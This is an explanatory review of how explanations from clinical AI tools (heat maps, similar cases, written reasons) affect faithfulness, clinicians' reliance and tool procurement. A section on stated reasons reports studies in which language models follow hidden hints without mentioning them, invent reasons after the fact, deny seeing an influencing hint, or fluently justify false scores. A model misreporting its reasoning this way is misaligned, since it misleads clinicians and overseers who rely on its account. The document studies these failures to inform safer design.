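*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the benchmark group's chosen point, on average, and 66% less often for lung lesions. It did worst on small findings and complex shapes. When measured by the overlap of whole areas, it beat the benchmark group for two findings.

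A heat map that misses the feature may still be faithful. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have used clues elsewhere in the image, which the map showed correctly. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which, because agreement with a radiologist measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

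A clinician mainly needs to know whether a heat map can expose a wrong answer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false. If heat maps protect clinicians from such errors, the maps for false findings should look worse than the maps for correct ones.

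The heat maps mostly did not help separate correct flags from false ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the margins. For the convolutional network, this measure had an AUC of 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.49 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the network's score and its threshold, which needs no map, did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 57% of this network's flags were false. Keeping the half with scores furthest above the threshold cut that to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it only to 50%. At the training hospital, choosing by map was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

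This is probably because a network that raises a confident false alarm has detected strong evidence for the finding in the chest, just as it does for a true alarm. In a network like this one, the map's values add up to the score, apart from a constant, before the software removes the negative ones. The map shows how the score is spread over the image, so it cannot provide an independent check on it.

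These maps had also passed the scrambling test, so a pass guarantees little. Still, "in the chest" is a crude standard, and a radiologist would also notice a map that pointed to the wrong lung. No radiologists took part in this experiment, so it is stronger evidence against using the maps as a simple automatic check than against using them to help an expert reader.

Small studies that ask clinicians to rate maps can produce much more favourable results. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 chest X-ray maps and found that 95% matched the expected region fully or partly. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the study could not show whether the maps are worse when the network is wrong. Results also vary with the type of scan. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps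 from a network that read three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion.

Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. The software hides parts of the image, starting with those brightest on the heat map, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall or recover faster than it would if the parts were hidden or restored in random order.

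The result of a deletion test depends heavily on how the software hides a region. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a network that classified breast MRI scans. When they painted regions black, average confidence during the test was 0.347 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.355 in random order, so the map looked barely better than random. When they made the network skip the regions, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares look like nothing in the training data, so they disrupt the network's output wherever they fall. The order of the best two methods also changed. The network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but a supplier who quotes a faithfulness score needs to say how it hid regions of the image.

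### Similar cases

Some tools support a prediction by showing similar past images from patients whose diagnosis is known. The developer first runs an archive of images through the network and stores the list of numbers it computes for each image shortly before giving its answer. When a new image arrives, the software finds the archived images whose lists are closest to the new one's. It may then show only those whose label matches its prediction.

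Suppose a tool mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole. Of the 50 closest images in the archive, 30 show harmless moles and 20 show melanomas. The tool shows the dermatologist the three closest harmless moles, which look very much like the patient's. All three are real cases with biopsy results, but they support the wrong diagnosis. If the tool had predicted melanoma, it could have shown three equally convincing melanomas. A larger archive makes this problem worse because almost any prediction will have close matches in it.

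Searching without regard to the predicted label helps. Learning that 20 of the 50 most similar images were melanomas would worry a dermatologist far more than seeing three harmless moles would reassure her, although the proportion also depends on how many melanomas the archive holds. But the search and the prediction use the same list of numbers, so if the network has confused a melanoma with harmless moles, most of the similar images will probably show harmless moles too.

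Aktas and colleagues advise checking whether the archive represents the patients concerned. They also describe prototype models, which learn a set of typical images and calculate the prediction from how similar the patient's image is to them. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, does not use the archive to make its prediction, so deleting the archive would not change its answer. Even a prototype model may treat two photographs as similar because of the lighting rather than the disease.

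### Three sources of written reasons

Written explanations can come from very different software, including a language model that justifies another model's output. The invented risk model from the previous section used only heart rate and age, and gave one patient a 25% risk. A language model that receives this score might write, "A fast heart rate at this age raises concern about infection." This is medically sensible, but the risk model contains nothing about infection. If a fault changed the score to 5%, the language model might explain just as fluently that anxious patients often have a fast pulse. Developers can test for this by giving the language model false scores and checking whether it produces justifications for them. Supplying SHAP values as well would keep the text closer to the right inputs, but would carry over SHAP's faults.

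A language model can also give written reasons for its own triage advice. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so reasons written after the advice cannot have affected it. Reasons written before the advice, which researchers call a chain of thought, may or may not affect it. Developers train these models to write text that reads like careful reasoning, but that text may not describe the calculation behind the advice.

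The third arrangement involves no such guesswork. Software that applies NEWS2 can print "urgent review: one observation scored 3" because that rule triggered the alert. The quotation is faithful by design, and anyone with the chart can check it. The rule itself can still be a bad one, as the oxygen scale in the first version of NEWS showed. The quotation can also mislead if a language model interprets the patient's own words before the rules apply. If the model turns "bit of indigestion" into "chest pain: no", the software will correctly quote a rule for patients without chest pain, and the quotation will not show the model's mistake. A language model can also quote a guideline that it did not follow, which looks identical on the screen to a rule that the software applied. Changing the rule and rerunning the case would distinguish the two.

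### How often stated reasons miss what mattered

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises the most direct medical measurement, a 2026 experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. They deleted steps one at a time from a model's written reasoning on medical questions and checked whether the answer changed. Only about 10% of the steps made a difference on their own, and deleting steps improved answers about as often as it harmed them. The 10% figure probably understates the influence of the text as a whole, because if two steps make the same point, deleting either one changes nothing, even if the answer depends on that point. Still, a clinician who reads ten steps is unlikely to guess that about nine of them could be deleted individually without changing the answer.

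Written reasons can also omit something that changed the answer. To detect this, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model follows it and whether its reasons mention it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints can change a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasons. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also made up reasons after the fact on realistic questions with no planted bias, at rates that varied widely between commercial models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models even deny having seen a hint that demonstrably affected their answer.

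Referral letters contain many hints that could affect a tool's urgency rating without appearing in its written reasons. A tester could add "her daughter thinks it is just anxiety" to a description of chest pain, then check whether the urgency drops and whether the reasons mention the daughter's opinion. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that background details can shift a language model's triage level, in some cases regardless of what the detail suggests. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that information beyond the patient's opening complaint did not improve triage performance. A rationale that lists the blood pressure and medical history may therefore overstate how much they influenced the decision.

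Researchers disagree about how to count omissions. Papers cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that measured rates depend on the software that grades the text. This objection is fair, because a hint might only prompt a model to consider an answer that it then supports on good grounds. But it does not excuse a triage rationale that leaves out the daughter's opinion when that opinion lowered the patient's priority.

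### Why people defer to written reasoning

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that step-by-step text makes software seem to think, and so seem like something a person could trust with a judgement. They argue that people defer to the software only if they also believe it is better than they are, a belief encouraged by computers' reputation for precision. Some products show users a summary written by a smaller model instead of the model's full text.

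Lack and colleagues use the comparison of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long its cycle will take. The owner soon learns to ignore the estimate because she can see when the machine stops. A triage nurse often can't check the tool's advice this way, since she may never hear what happened to a patient she sent to a pharmacy. How well the explanation is written is then one of the few things she can judge. Lack and colleagues also cite a study in which some participants, when shown an explanation that contradicted medical facts, said that "the model must know something I don't".

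Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage asking models for reasons to show to users. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own, and it cites research in which experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. A complete ban seems to go too far, because a sentence such as "the patient reports pain spreading to the left arm" gives the nurse a fact to check against the form, even if that fact played no part in the score. But Lack and colleagues are right that faithfulness alone would not solve the problem, because a model can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer and the reader may still accept that answer.

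| Kind of explanation | What it shows | How to test its faithfulness | What a non-technical reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Roughly which regions raised the score | Scramble the model and see whether the map changes; hide the bright regions and see whether confidence falls | The model saw the disease there, so the answer is right |
| Similar cases | Past images that the network places close to this one | Search without filtering by predicted label; for a prototype model, change the prototypes and rerun it | Patients like this one had this diagnosis, so this patient has it too |
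| Language model justifying another model's score | A plausible medical story that fits the score | Supply a false score and see whether the text defends it | The risk model reasoned in this way |
| Language model's reasons for its own advice | Text that may or may not have influenced the advice | Delete steps, or change a detail in the case, and compare the advice with the reasons | These are all the reasons, and each one counted |
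| Quoted rule | The rule that the software applied, if the quotation comes from the rule engine | Change the rule or the inputs and rerun the case | The rule is sound, and the software understood the patient's words |

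## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians ask for explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute-care staff, 79% of survey respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. An emergency physician said in an interview that even a black box had to "make logical sense".

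Explanations are meant to help clinicians follow a tool when its reasons are good and overrule it when they are bad. Several research teams have tested this by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without explanations. So far, the benefits seem smaller and less reliable than the demand for explanations would suggest.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A study of explanations may measure whether clinicians like or trust a tool, how confident they are in their own decisions, or how many of those decisions are right. It may also measure appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking, but ignoring a tool that is right is also a failure.

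Higher accuracy does not imply more appropriate reliance. Suppose a nurse sorts 100 patients into urgent and non-urgent, using a tool that is right about 80 of them. These invented figures show how many patients she sorts correctly:

| | Tool right (80 patients) | Tool wrong (20 patients) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Nurse with the tool's output | 70 | 9 | 79 |
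| Nurse with output and explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The explanation raises her total by one, which a supplier could truthfully report as an improvement. But it does this by making her agree with the tool more often, so she now catches 4 of its 20 mistakes instead of 9. If those mistakes are mostly missed emergencies, the department is worse off.

Ratings of trust are even further from what a health service needs to know. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their trust in an AI's diagnoses, first without explanations and then with them. Explanations raised the average rating by 17.5%. The ratings also depended heavily on agreement, averaging 7.6 when the clinician shared the AI's opinion and 4.8 when she did not. More trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it, and a clinician who trusts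 it mainly when it agrees with her is getting reassurance rather than a check on her judgement.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured trust, confidence, accuracy and appropriate reliance in one experiment. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images unaided, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of past scans that the model had matched to the new one.

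The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Participants' confidence rose slightly at each step. Their trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen. They relied on the model appropriately for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, which was not a significant difference either.

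Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but those who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped. Those reports are a weak basis for planning, partly because there were only ten participants and partly because Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research on prescribing in which perceived usefulness did not match influence. Everyone also did the three stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

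The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants would on average have done better to copy its predictions. Explanations could have helped a great deal just by persuading participants to use the model more, but they barely helped.

### When the tool is wrong

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports a large American trial that tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. In the trial, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked through nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They used the symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, two cases had no AI input, six had an AI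 prediction, and one had advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, and this model's maps highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such an obvious fault and stop relying on the model.

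Mostly they did not. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the predictions changed that figure as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and the recovery was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. At a triage desk, that kind of error would lengthen the queue for everyone else. A model could just as easily be biased towards false reassurance. The Michigan team's example is a model that learns from records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, and so rates women as low risk.

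These heat maps displayed the fault openly, unlike the misleading ones described in the previous section. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Heat maps are often imprecise even when a model is right, so a doctor who saw coloured ribs might reasonably have blamed a poorly drawn map. The trial has limits. It was a web survey, its participants were younger than average, and each saw only six predictions, too few to learn how a model tends to behave. But a clinician who has just started using a new tool is similarly unfamiliar with its behaviour.

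Written reasons are easier to understand than heat maps, which makes them more persuasive, and this can help or harm decisions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a justification written by a language model, GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published the final version under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

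DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports from the published paper that when the AI was wrong, the bare prediction reduced the public's accuracy by 14.6 points and the written explanation reduced it by 21.1 points. When the AI was right, the written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points and the bare prediction raised it by 8.6 points, according to the 2025 preprint for the latter figure. The effects of heat maps and similar images fell in between in both cases. So people followed the AI more when the format was more persuasive, whether the AI was right or wrong.

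Because the AI was usually right, written explanations still raised accuracy more on average than the bare prediction did, by 7.7 points against 4.8. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a better or worse model, a buyer could expect explanations to raise average accuracy as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold applies only if all mistakes matter equally. If a mistake on the cases the AI got wrong mattered five times as much, the model would have to be right about 87% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time.

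The explanations for wrong diagnoses rarely contained false details. In one case the AI called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and the language model pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. The observation was plausible, and asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Somebody without medical training could confirm the description from the photograph and become more certain of the wrong answer. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people were also more confident about their wrong answers when a language model had explained them.

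The 153 primary care physicians in the second half of the study did better, although they had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. Incorrect predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with the prediction. Xu and colleagues describe expertise as a firewall, because physicians compare the explanation with what they already know.

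This finding is weaker than it looks because the physicians' first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without lowering her score. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians started at 73% accuracy, and wrong predictions lowered it a lot. Xu and colleagues tried to address this problem by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. That supports the idea that expertise helps, but each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions and was counted as deferring if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. On a task this hard, people who judge independently will often be counted as deferring too.

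### How much accuracy explanations add

According to DHInsights, the physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the explanations did harm. It also gives no sign that adding them made physicians more accurate.

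One useful effect of the explanations was that physicians' confidence better matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, but a study that counts correct diagnoses from photographs does not measure that benefit.

The best result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked unaided, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading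 to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, and 7.2 points more often than those who received only a diagnosis. The second figure better isolates the value of the explanation, but it is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points).

The diagnoses shown to the groups also differed in accuracy. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step changed its answers, and it was right in about 80% of cases, compared with 75% without step-by-step reasoning. If most radiologists followed the model's answers, this 5-point difference would account for much of the 7.2-point gain.

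Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's answer and explanation were correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. They point out, fairly, that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI made the most difference. But GPT-4's answer changed with the format in those cases, so those cases cannot show the effect of the explanation alone.

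The radiologists' choices also give a reason for doubt. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped radiologists to notice the model's errors. Here is how often they adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, and when both were right:

| Format | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 30.6% | 90.1% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 80.0% | 87.7% |
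| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8% |

Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses much less often when shown step-by-step reasoning than when shown the list of five, but no less often than when shown the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they still adopted the diagnosis 94% of the time. They seem to have mostly judged the diagnosis against the scan, as they would have without the reasoning.

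Radiologists who received a list of five possible causes followed wrong advice far more often, even though such a list would seem to encourage an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list feels complete, so readers stop looking for a diagnosis that is not on it. Anyone building a triage screen that lists five possible reasons for a patient's breathlessness should probably first test whether it makes nurses less likely to think of a sixth.

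A review of experiments from many fields found a smaller average effect than the radiology study. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made a decision with a right and a wrong answer. AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over AI without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of the people who saw only the AI's output, where 50% would mean no difference.

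Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, such as unclear random allocation or selective reporting. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk of bias, and by 0.05, which was not significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it attributed the output to inputs, showed similar examples, or described what would have to change for a different output. These studies are not all medical, and overall accuracy can hide a change in reliance, as the nurse example shows. Still, the better studies, taken together, do not support a supplier's claim that adding explanations will make staff much more accurate.

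### Expertise, timing and things a reader can check

Studies disagree partly because their participants differed. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which explanations did not significantly help specialists but could help other clinicians. In Xu and colleagues' study, the public also gained most from written explanations when the AI was right. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, similarly finds that trainees and non-specialists often gain more from AI assistance than experts do. This is probably because they have more to gain from following a good tool, and for the same reason they have more to lose from following a bad one. Among the public, people who answered correctly only when the AI was right had been less accurate beforehand (65.8%) than everyone else (72.5%).

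This is a worry for English general practice, where a receptionist may be reading the screen. A doctor can judge whether "no red-flag symptoms" is a sensible summary of what a patient typed. A receptionist with no clinical training is closer to the members of the public who looked at moles, although sorting requests is a different task and receptionists learn a lot on the job. Patients who read a triage tool's advice at home are closer still. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says that for a less experienced user the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

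When people see the AI's answer also affects how much they depend on it. Half of the participants in the skin study gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. This suggests that physicians' ability to resist the AI's errors depends partly on forming an opinion before seeing the tool's.

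Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which early suggestions improved diagnostic accuracy and suggestions that arrived after a doctor had formed a hypothesis hardly helped. The two findings would be consistent if early advice has more influence, so that it helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong. The better order then depends on which of the tool's errors staff need to catch. A health service that wants the nurse to act as an independent check should let her record her own urgency level first. The Patchs screenshots from the Manchester project show software that does the reverse, filling in the triage decision in advance. A practice may decide that pre-filling is worthwhile because it saves time, but it should not then count the member of staff who clicks "confirm" as a full second opinion.

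*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of the 11 was an experiment in which people who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also found over-reliance or a tendency to look for confirmation, particularly when an explanation was highly reassuring or time was short.

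*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no help. An explanation should therefore reduce automation bias if it makes the output easier to verify, but increase it if it only makes the output sound better.

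A triage tool might flag a patient and display "heart rate 140: +11 points". The nurse can check the heart rate in seconds by taking the pulse, but she has no way to check whether it should add 11 points. If the sensor has slipped, the reading is the useful part of the explanation. The error was harder to catch in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. Clinicians could see that the heat map lay over the bones, but they had to work out for themselves that this made the prediction worthless, and most of the harm remained.

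### From a web survey to a triage desk

None of the four experiments took place in live triage. Participants diagnosed a disease or estimated gestational age, usually from a screen, and nobody's care depended on their answers. The results therefore apply better to some parts of a busy triage nurse's work than to others.

In some ways a nurse is better protected than the people in the experiments. She can see and question the patient. The physicians in the skin study had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history, so they lacked much of the information a doctor would normally use to contradict a machine. A nurse also uses the same tool for months and may learn that it overreacts to, say, a fast pulse in anxious patients. But she will probably discover its false alarms much sooner than the emergencies it missed among patients she sent elsewhere.

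In other ways she is worse off. The step-by-step explanations for radiologists averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare output. Reading 189 words would take about 45 seconds at an ordinary pace, which is a long time to spend looking at the screen if she has only a few minutes for each patient. Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations did not slow their participants significantly, but those explanations were pictures, and there was no queue. In a busy department, many explanations will go unread. An unread explanation cannot correct a mistake, but its presence may still make the tool seem more trustworthy.

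Another difference is how often the tool is wrong. The public in the skin study saw two wrong predictions in twelve, a low error rate for triage. In the Luzhou model from the first section, 105 of 147 flags were false. A nurse who answered that many false alarms might start to dismiss flags altogether, and we can learn little about this kind of under-reliance from an experiment with a mostly correct AI. Explanations might help her dismiss false alarms quickly and take the true ones seriously, but they might also give her a convenient reason to dismiss every flag. Settling this would require a trial that varied the explanation while keeping the tool, threshold and staff the same. The trial would need to count the urgent patients who waited too long as well as record the nurses' opinions of the screen.

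The most reliable lesson from the vignette experiments is probably a narrower one about hurried staff. Clinicians with time to think and no interruptions still followed a biased model when its heat map was obviously misplaced, so hurried staff are unlikely to catch a subtler fault from a similar display.

### What is worth putting on the screen

*AI Triage in Primary Care* recommends that explanations in general practice aim for trust that matches a tool's competence, rather than persuasion. It suggests a short list of the main reasons for escalating a request, an indication of uncertainty, a prompt that requires a human decision in high-risk borderline cases, and advice for the patient, consistent with the tool's reasons, on what to do if things get worse. It also recommends consistent explanations for nearly identical patients. These recommendations draw on research into clinical decision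 support in general, so they are sensible starting points, but a design based on them still needs testing.

The list of reasons is most useful when it consists of facts about the patient that staff can confirm. "Patient wrote: tight chest since this morning" prompts a receptionist to read the patient's own words, where she may notice something the software missed, whereas "High cardiac risk profile" gives her nothing to check. True facts can still support a wrong conclusion, as with the mole that was asymmetrical but harmless, so confirming them is not enough for someone who cannot weigh them. For staff without clinical training, the screen should also show when to fetch a clinician.

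Missing information should appear near the top of an explanation. The invented patient in the first section scored 6 on NEWS2, which calls for an urgent response, and 2 of those points came from a breathing rate of 22. If nobody had entered the breathing rate and the software had treated it as normal, the total would have been 4, too low for an urgent response. With a message such as "breathing rate missing, counted as normal", the nurse can see what is wrong and how to correct it. The message also appears when the score is low and she would otherwise have little reason to ask for an explanation.

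*Who Is the Surgeon Now* argues that communicating uncertainty may matter more than post-hoc explanations, because clinicians need to know when not to trust an output. That seems right, but clinicians may not act on a displayed confidence level. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians gave almost the same trust ratings when the AI showed low certainty (6.96) as when it showed high certainty (6.95). It might be better for a triage tool to withhold its category when it is unsure and prompt the nurse to assess the patient from scratch. This gives the nurse more work, so it is practical only if the tool is unsure about a fairly small share of patients and its uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

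Some of a tool's weaknesses are known before the patient arrives. For orthopaedic images, *Who Is the Surgeon Now* lists rare variants, severe deformity, metal left by earlier operations and the growth plates in children's bones. Similarly, the Royal College of Physicians warns against using NEWS2 in pregnancy. If the screen displayed that warning whenever a patient's record showed she was pregnant, the nurse would have a definite reason to disregard a low score, without having to work out from a row of coloured bars that the score was never meant for this patient.

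## What explanations and supplier documents tell a manager

A nurse who doubts an explanation can examine the patient again, but a manager choosing a tool must rely on what suppliers send in response to a tender, the formal invitation to bid for a contract. Suppose the manager of an urgent care centre wants software to help staff decide which patients a doctor sees first. Her tender asks bidders to "explain how the AI reaches its decisions". They reply with a ranking of the most important inputs, a demonstration, a white paper and a model card. She wants to know whether the tool will work with her patients and staff, which patients it will fail, and who will be accountable for those failures.

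### A ranking, a demonstration and a white paper

The ranking is usually a bar chart of feature attributions averaged over many patients. It can help to reveal an odd input, but two products can have the same ranking and perform very differently. Here are invented results for two tools tested on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom were urgent:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important inputs, in order | Breathing rate, age, oxygen level, pulse | Breathing rate, age, oxygen level, pulse |
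| Urgent patients flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Urgent patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 190 | 190 |

Product B's score might, for example, barely change at a breathing rate of 22 but change sharply at 30. Breathing rate would still top its ranking because it greatly changes the scores of a few very breathless patients, but patients with moderately fast breathing would go unflagged. The charting software uses only the inputs and the scores, not what happened to the patients, so the chart cannot show how many urgent patients the tool missed.

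The supplier usually picks the patients shown in a demonstration. Product B flagged 30 urgent patients correctly, so its supplier could easily fill a demonstration with successes. The manager can see how the screen looks and how long it takes to read, which partly determines whether the tool will work with her staff. She would learn more about whom it fails by asking to see some of the 20 patients it missed, with the explanations the software gave for their low scores.

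A white paper is the supplier's own report on how it built and tested the tool. It may give the number of missed patients and false alarms, but the supplier chooses which results to include. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020) advises buyers to ask for details of validation tests. External validation, run by a third party, is stronger evidence than the supplier's own tests.

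Even a good test may not predict how useful a tool will be in a particular place. Joshi and Cushnan describe a hospital trust that planned to use lung nodule detection software in senior meetings about cancer patients. It added little there, because several specialists had already reviewed each case. It was much more useful in a screening exercise where the doctors reading the images were not chest specialists. A white paper on accuracy could not have shown this, because the software's usefulness depended on who was reading the scans.

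Accountability depends on the contract and the law, not on these materials. Even if the materials are all accurate, the tool can still select the wrong patients if the label is a poor stand-in for what the service wants to know.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known example is an American algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm was a typical commercial product, and they cite industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

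The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. Ill people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose two women both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and her care costs $7,000 a year. A model that predicts cost will give the second woman a lower score, and that score will probably be an accurate forecast of her costs. She would have to become much sicker than the first woman before their scores matched.

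Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual checks would not have caught the fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A supplier could have broken down its accuracy figures by race, as careful buyers request, and found nothing wrong. Removing race from the inputs would not have solved the problem, because the models were trained to predict spending, which was itself unequal.

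An attribution would probably have looked sensible too. The leading inputs of a cost model are likely to include previous hospital stays, the number of medicines and long-term illnesses, which a doctor would also expect to see in a score for medical need. SHAP could have divided the score among these inputs faithfully. A chart in dollars might have led somebody to ask why, but a chart in points of "risk" would not have shown that the model was predicting cost.

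A manager could have exposed the fault by asking what the tool was trained to predict. A truthful answer, "next year's costs", would naturally have prompted the manager to ask about patients who are very ill but cost little.

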